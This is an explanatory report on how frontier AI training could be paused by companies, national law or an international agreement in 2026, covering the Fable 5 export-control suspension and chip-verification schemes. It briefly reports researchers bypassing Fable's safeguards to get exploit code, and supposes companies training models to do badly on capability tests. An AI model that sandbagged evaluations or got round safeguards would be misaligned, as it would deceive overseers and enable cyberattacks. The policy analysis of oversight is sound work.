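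On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also suspended general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

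Anthropic has held models back for longer than this before. It kept Mythos from release between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that it had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months. But such a delay, like a ban on public releases, doesn't stop training.

### What carried on

Customers could keep using the models they already had through all of these pauses. Research also continued, and OpenAI kept doing smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, when its RL pause had just ended or was about to, its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices it charges customers. In terms of the research equation, OpenAI lost some experimental compute for a few weeks,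 but its methods could still improve.

Companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest RL run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run to date. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but most of the training must have come before the pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It had already put off its next pretraining run when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. All of these models were far enough along that the pauses could delay them by weeks at most.

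Google announced no comparable pause. Freedom Bunker reports that it launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The best public model therefore improved through the autumn, whatever was happening inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether the pauses show up in the data

No public measure of capability shows a slowdown that anyone could attribute to these pauses. The ECI frontier rises about 14 points a year, so if OpenAI's two-week pause delayed its models by a full two weeks, they would score about half a point lower at any given date than they otherwise would. A six-week delay would lower scores by about 1.6 points. Both differences are smaller than the index's margins of error, about two points. Time horizons double about every four months, so a two-week delay would make a company's longest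 horizon about 8% shorter than it would otherwise be, and a six-week delay about 21% shorter. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon.

The frontier also advances in steps, with each new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart, and an outsider who doesn't know the original schedule can't tell whether the gap would have been nine weeks without the September pause. Because several companies have similarly capable models, a delay at one of them may not change the best public score.

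A pause would probably have to hold back every leading company for three or four months to be clearly visible. At the recent pace of progress, a delay that long would amount to 3.5 to 4.7 points, about twice the margin of error. The effect would appear only after the models already in the pipeline had come out. Anthropic's next pretraining run is an extreme case, since a model that starts training in January 2027 is unlikely to reach the public before the middle of that year. Data from inside the companies could in principle show an effect earlier, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is far too uncertain to show a loss of a few weeks.

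The new safeguards may have set OpenAI back more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If all of its training carried that overhead, the same chips would deliver about a sixth less training. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the ECI rises with compute, the loss would be about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. This is an upper limit, because much of training involves no monitored inference, and the loss would occur only once, with no lasting effect on the rate of growth. Still, the comparison suggests that the changes a company makes during a pause can matter as much as the pause's length.

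A two-week pause still gives a company time to fix its security before it trains a more capable model, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted. But it is a poor test of what a long freeze would do to capability.

### The letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No laboratory paused training in response.

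The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Its request is much weaker than the one made in 2023. It asks the US government to help build the means of slowing down in case they become necessary, but sets no length for a pause and no limit on capability. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

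A company can support that option without stopping anything. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes him as part of a debate about what the letter means. On Ball's reading, the letter is about limiting a future acceleration, so development could continue at its current pace or even speed up.

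The pauses that followed were closer to what the 2023 letter asked for, because companies did stop some training. But they were far shorter than six months, and each company chose its own dates and decided when it had done enough. An incident in the company's own systems usually triggered the pause. Pressure from the letters may have made a pause easier to announce, but the security failures OpenAI described are enough to explain why it stopped.

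### What stands in the way of a joint pause

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. A six-week delay would have used up nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's seven-week lead over Fable 5.1. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two rivals that both pause for six weeks stay in the same order and gain time for safety work, but if only one pauses, the other gains six weeks and perhaps some customers. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a more capable model.

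The companies would therefore like to stop together or not at all, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. Anthropic's summer pause shows how hard a pause is to observe from outside. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped what many people had taken for a promise to pause alone. It had always reserved the right to drop it if its rivals made no similar commitments.

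AI companies could explicitly agree to pause together, but the agreement might be illegal. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products or slow research could count as one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back competition in pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions don't provide much protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety. AI companies would have a better case than the carmakers, since their agreement would aim to prevent harm, but they would still have to expect a legal challenge. Exchanging detailed training schedules to prove compliance could also raise antitrust problems, because competitors are not supposed to coordinate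 by sharing such information.

Each company may lawfully decide to pause for its own reasons, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, which may be partly why *Pacing the Frontier* addresses the government. In its August post, Anthropic likewise asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", where "lawful" probably refers to antitrust. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, so the legal obstacle isn't necessarily permanent. But the companies would still need a plan specific enough to submit, with a start date, a list of the runs that must stop and a rule for when they may resume.

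Uneven participation is probably the harder problem. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the July letter, but Fortune lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that endorsed it. A joint pause by those two would have left Google free to launch its Gemini 4 models and train their successors. Each company that stays out puts those that pause at a greater disadvantage, and an agreement among US companies would not cover developers in China, which include some of the strongest.

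### Self-interest and the companies' reply

Many critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints about the July letter and finds merit in all of them: large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford, signing is an easy way to look virtuous, the signatories are naive about China, and an industry that wants to stop could just do so. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the first complaint again in November about Amodei's proposals for legislation. He argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

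Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was putting off pretraining "for more than a month", and it listed this among the risks to investors. It released the products that earn it money in the meantime. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading, but an index provider added the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

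Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay set progress back six weeks or whether some of the delay would have happened anyway, for instance because the data or the chips weren't ready.

The companies reply that their caution has already set them back. OpenAI says that its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead, and he has said that holding back Mythos probably lost it a good part of a several-month lead. He says Anthropic doesn't simply stop because he considers a general pause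 "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

thezvi criticises this reply from the opposite direction to Le Pogam. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, because the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. This is a fair objection to the promise to stop, which is worth little without a test that could show when to keep it.

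Outside evaluators could answer some of the doubts on both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but thezvi reports that they have so far granted less, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after frontier training had resumed.

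## Stopping training by national law

A law can bind every AI company in a country on the same day, so none of them has to risk pausing alone. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order US companies to slow frontier development with almost no preparation, though parts of the project's plan may need approval from Congress. How fast an order would work depends mostly on whether it covers a model's release or its training. Governments have cut off access to well-known finished models at very short notice, as Italy did in 2023 and the United States did in 2026, but there is no public record of a government ordering a company to stop training a model.

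### Powers over release and over training

The EU AI Act contains the clearest power over the release of AI models. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It would normally evaluate the model and talk to the provider first, so a recall would probably take weeks or months.

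The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Officials may therefore hear of a large run while it is still going, but the Act gives them no explicit power to halt it. A recall would cover only the European market, and the company could go on training its next model in Texas.

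Three US states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic supported all three, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes them as transparency legislation. Developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. A state can act against a developer that hides this information, but these laws don't give it the power to stop a training run.

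As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that lets a federal agency license, cap or halt frontier training. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of models before their release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, so this may change in 2027.

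The best-known proposals still focus on models that are finished or running. Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced with bipartisan support, would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill for the reason stated in its title.

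The remaining option is emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and make companies put defence orders first, and AI Futures Project mentions it as a way to control the supply of compute. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, the president uses the Act to shut down the most advanced projects of trailing US companies and sell most of their chips to the leader, whose work then speeds up. In a much milder real precedent, President Biden invoked the Act in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress wrote the Act to increase production, so a president who used it to keep chips idle would be on weak legal ground.

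The other law a president might use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Act covers not only exports but also dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, though it bars controls on "informational materials". When an American company trains a model on its own chips in the US, there is little foreign interest in the property for an order to restrict. A president could sign an order under either Act within a day, but a court might suspend it almost as quickly.

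### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the model. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's sudden ban to measure how much programmers relied on the chatbot. They followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the ban. Their preferred measure of output was whether a user published a release, a version of a program that others can install. Among users who named an employer or another organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the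 first two business days of the ban, compared with an average daily chance of 2.4%.

This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that output fell by about 50%, but the estimate is very imprecise. With a standard error of half a percentage point, the 95% interval runs from roughly a 9% fall to a 91% fall. The researchers found no significant change in these users' total activity or in the code they submitted, and no significant change of any kind among users without an organisation. The effect on releases was no longer significant over the next three business days. It seems fair to say that the ban disrupted some people's work for two days, but not that it halved the output of Italian programmers.

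Italians also found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Compared with this estimate, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be abroad, rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The researchers suspect that programmers lost output because they spent time on these workarounds. *Beyond Code* (2025), which looks only at the first week to limit the effect of workarounds, finds that productivity in Italy was 8.7% lower. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

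Programmers now hand far more of their work to AI, so a ban on using it would disrupt more work today, and people would try harder to evade it. A programmer would need only a VPN to reach a chatbot abroad. A ban on training would be harder to evade because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and few people could hide one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

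According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

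The Commerce Department caused the suspension, acting on Amazon's report. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and saw no other way to comply, so within hours it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, for the government's case that the flaw could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku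 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the test itself, but outsiders could easily repeat it, so exaggerating the results would have been risky.

The government could move so fast because it used export law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular kind of export as soon as it arrives, without public notice or rulemaking. Such letters usually stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

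But the legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it, but Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

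By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Some US organisations got Mythos back on 26 June, and the public got Fable back on 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal and argues that officials had only blunt tools because the country has no standard process for such cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That sounds a lot like the licensing that the White House had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

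Most users could easily switch to another model. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and The Next Web reports that developers went back to Anthropic's earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some tried Chinese alternatives. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, a cheap open-weight model, became the third most popular among users of Kilo's coding tool on one large marketplace for models. Kilo sells access to such models, and a ranking among its own customers is weak evidence about the wider market. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026). But few companies can have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been out, and losing a model that had been in use for a year would be much more disruptive.

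The longer-lasting damage may be to trust, because a government that often withdraws models will push users towards models it cannot withdraw. Lawfare reports that a Japanese AI company advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, a US defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models.

The letter did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company launched its next model, Opus 5, in late July. But it did cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the newest model. A control on the weights alone would not affect customers but would still keep foreign employees from accessing the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. If the Commerce Department sent such a letter to every frontier company, it could badly disrupt training overnight. This is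 probably the closest thing to an existing US power over training, but it would be a very clumsy one, since American staff could continue training.

### Rules for dividing up compute

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published four options for stopping training. It suggests that the government begin with the simplest, which bans all training and reserves every chip for serving outside customers. Developers could still make progress under this ban by stockpiling training data and by making inference more efficient, which would let the same chips run more agents.

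The second option lets some training resume. At least 70% of a company's compute would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, so that regulators wouldn't need to distinguish safety work from capability work. If it used that share for capability research, it would fund the work itself and its rivals would get the results. Auditors would have to approve any exceptions to publication, such as for code that reveals a model's design. The group would set the minimum safety share at about 5% at first and raise it only once the arrangement produced safety work without much capability progress. Its projections assume that spillovers would still help capability research as much as another 5% of compute.

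Suppose a company now uses half its compute for research. The remaining 5% of its compute is a tenth of that, so by the earlier research equation its methods would improve by only about 14% in a year. Counting the spillovers, the company would have a fifth of its present research compute, and its methods would improve by 27%.

However, the rule fixes a share of compute rather than an amount. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a company that grew at that rate would be back at today's research compute in about two years. Large training runs could also continue. Final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which in this example is 5% of the total, so a company that gave up its experiments could still train a model as big as before. To guard against this, the group would measure capabilities and tighten the shares when progress was too fast. Companies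 could respond by training models to do badly on the tests, although the group expects auditors to catch most attempts.

The third option doesn't limit compute, but it bars AI models from assisting AI research until at least nine months after they finish training. Companies could get around this rule wherever the definition of AI research is open to dispute. For example, an engineer who asks the newest model to speed up a database might be improving a product or a training pipeline, and an auditor would have to decide which. Companies could also keep using their chips and human researchers, so the rule would slow frontier AI development but not stop it.

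The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would judge each company's plans in advance, and a company could train as fast as it liked while it stayed below the limit. In its example, the group assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and that the ceiling could cut it to about 40%. If the risks were independent, three companies that each used their full 1% would reach a total risk of 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30 months. A monthly ceiling therefore has to fall as the slowdown gets longer, or the extra time adds to the total risk.

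The group considers this the best option if done well, but also the easiest to corrupt because it depends on estimates that nobody can check. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. METR already publishes risk reports on several companies, but the reports contain no such estimates.

### Waiting periods and a moving limit

Amodei's proposal resembles the nine-month rule but with a much shorter delay. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying this out with a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

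During a wait, research continues with the previous model instead of the new one. The loss is the difference in capability between the two, which depends on how fast models improve. The table shows this difference in ECI points, first at the present pace of 14 points a year and then at four times that pace.

| Wait | Points behind at the present pace | Points behind at four times the pace |
|---|---|---|
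| 14 days | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 9 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 14 |
| Nine months | 10.5 | 42 |

At today's pace, Anthropic's trial barely sets it back, and even a 90-day wait is a modest handicap. The same wait would matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development, which is when people worried about that most want to slow it down. AI Futures Project makes the same point about its nine-month rule and adds that sceptics should find the rule easy to accept, since it would hardly affect the slow progress they expect. All these waits have loopholes around the start date. A company that updates one model every week could argue that no single update advances the frontier, and a customer could use the new model for AI research while its developer waits.

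Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took a different approach on 30 November and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would evolve over time. Only this proposal would produce a true freeze, since every company that reached the limit would have to stop until someone raised it. But a regulator would need a measure of intelligence that still works above the human level. The ECI would need a lot more work to serve as one, as would time horizons, which depend on how long people take to do the same tasks. The companies could also raise the limit whenever they got close to it, unless an independent body set it.

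### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has stopped a line of research before. In October 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one.

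The government could act at once because it funded the research, but it could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a funding pause would barely affect them. The exemptions are more relevant to AI. Officials had to decide which experiments were dangerous enough to stop, and after a closer look they let almost half continue. A ban on AI capability research would cover far more projects, many of them harder to classify. The pause lasted more than three years because the government took that long to agree on a replacement policy, which is a reason to design the rules for resuming before ordering a stop.

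### Capture, enforcement and lost benefits

Large companies can influence rules in their own favor, and some rules favor them even without that influence. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily meet a requirement to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers. A newcomer with no product would have to rent out its chips or leave them idle. Exempting companies that use less than a set amount of compute would protect most small ones, as Amodei's testing threshold does, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

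A government may also use its powers against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months before the Fable letter, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. AI Futures Project argues that a fixed percentage binds every company equally, which makes favouritism easier to spot than in a system that relies on expert judgment. This is a good argument for crude rules, even if flexible ones would work better when applied honestly.

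Enforcement is harder. thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that they can be made difficult to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. AI Futures Project relies on auditors inside the companies, and thinks protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. That seems plausible for a complete stop, since hundreds of employees would notice a large training run. It seems less plausible for the 25% safety share or the nine-month rule, because an honest employee might not know whether the company was breaking the law.

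Opponents also argue that a national stop would give China the lead. AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China got close, and that without a stop, China may be able to steal new models from companies with poor security.

A stop would also delay some of AI's benefits. In opposing the Fable order, Transformer argued that switching these models off made people less safe, because they help defenders find flaws before attackers do. That objection is weaker against a stop in training, because customers would keep the models they have. They might even pay less for them, since under the first of the group's options companies could use their chips only to serve customers. The benefits delayed would be those of later models. In medicine, Amodei expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that regulators, who typically take seven to eight years over each, will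 be overwhelmed unless they change their methods. If he is right, slow approvals would limit the benefits for some years whether or not training continued, but a drug that a future model would have discovered would still reach patients later if that model were delayed.

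## An international halt and how it would be checked

A national law leaves companies abroad free to continue developing AI, and even a halt by both the United States and China would not last unless other countries joined. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Proposals still centre on these two countries because they have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring others in, either by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or by threatening sanctions.

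Neither government would take the other's word that it had halted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the checks into three questions: whether anyone is using registered chips for banned training, whether every newly made chip gets registered, and whether anyone is hiding chips made earlier. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI companies would worry that inspectors might copy what they saw, including the weights of the companies' best models.

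### Three designs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose the strictest design. They consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of an AI takeover. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around a deal called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict.

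| | Superintelligence agreement | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Training frontier models; making chips that can train them | A race to superintelligence from 2029; any advance beyond top human experts from 2035 |
| Allowed | Use of existing models; smaller training runs, with approval above 10^22 FLOP | Use of approved models, increasingly on chips that can do nothing else | Training in audited data centres until 2035; customer services |
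| Length | Possibly decades | About ten years, perhaps longer | Five years for the main pause |
| End | When superintelligence can be built safely | No fixed date; depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient | Planned restart in 2040 |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which would stop a country from evading the training limit through RL. Other proposals set the training limit somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

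Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but about four years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule without much trouble, but could hardly exceed the absolute limit unless it linked many such sites.

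The group accepts that its agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the US lead, cost industry and investors money, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, could change the limits later.

The hardwired pause uses hardware to limit training, which would otherwise have to be limited by law. Inference-only chips restrict operations that training needs, so training a new frontier model would be impractical even with a large number of them. Some designs go further and build one approved model into the circuits. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, such chips are not very attractive at present because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A freeze would remove that drawback. Once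 enough inference-only chips were available, governments would phase out older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The three also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where some training-capable chips could remain.

Chips with a model built in already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites one from Taalas, a company that AMD bought in August 2026. By Taalas's own figures, the chip runs a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at up to 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. That version has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so it isn't yet clear whether the approach works at the size customers would want.

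Plan A is mostly a slowdown. Both countries declare their chips, and all new training stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes in audited data centres, whose owners publish their designs and methods so that safety researchers everywhere can study them. In 2035, when models match top human experts, development stops for five years. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group prefers this to an indefinite halt because it expects such a halt to collapse within years or decades, and because the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence grows the longer the halt lasts.

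Critics find the technical side of Plan A much more complete than the political side. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that no monitoring system can give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes the claim that the deal requires no trust, since each side would still depend on the other's first declaration, on the inspectors and on whoever settles disputes. These objections also apply to the other two designs, arguably more strongly, because those would require governments to give up more.

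### Telling training from inference

A chip does similar arithmetic in training and in inference, so an inspector can't distinguish them by counting operations. The clearest difference is how the chips communicate. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in training, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step begins. In inference, a small group of chips can answer a customer's question without the rest of the data centre. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups, or measure the traffic on them.

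RL blurs this difference, because much of it is inference and looks like serving customers. Only the later adjustment of the weights looks like ordinary training, and it could take place in another building, so inspectors would also need to know what data leaves the site.

| Check | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Sales and company records exist; no international register |
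| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Possible as soon as governments allow access |
| Network monitoring | Whether chips exchange data as they would in training, and what leaves the site | Research |
| Rerunning samples of work | Whether chips did what their owner declared | Research |
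| Limits built into chips | Nothing directly; they block banned uses | Small-model inference chips exist; most other designs are research |

Registers are the most developed of these because so few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. An authority could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre or, in the worst case, order the factories to stop. *AI breakout time* adds that a $400 million lithography machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that checks on the location, owners and use of exported chips could be in place in about a year and could also support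 an international agreement.

Methods for proving what a chip is doing are much less mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each would record a hash, a short code calculated from the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it, and have a secure facility check it without exposing customers' messages. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The equipment would record which hardware did each piece of work and when, and independent computers would repeat some of the work to check that the results matched.

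Nobody has shown that such a system works well enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no known prototype that meets the standards its author thinks necessary. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

Inspectors could make up for some of this by watching people as well as machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to frontier companies and permission to read their messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would use monitoring systems the companies already run, so they could start without waiting for new devices. They might also be able to enforce narrow rules that no traffic measurement could check, such as a ban on AI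 systems doing research unsupervised. But companies would have to open their records to a rival power, and many would probably fight that harder than a limit on training.

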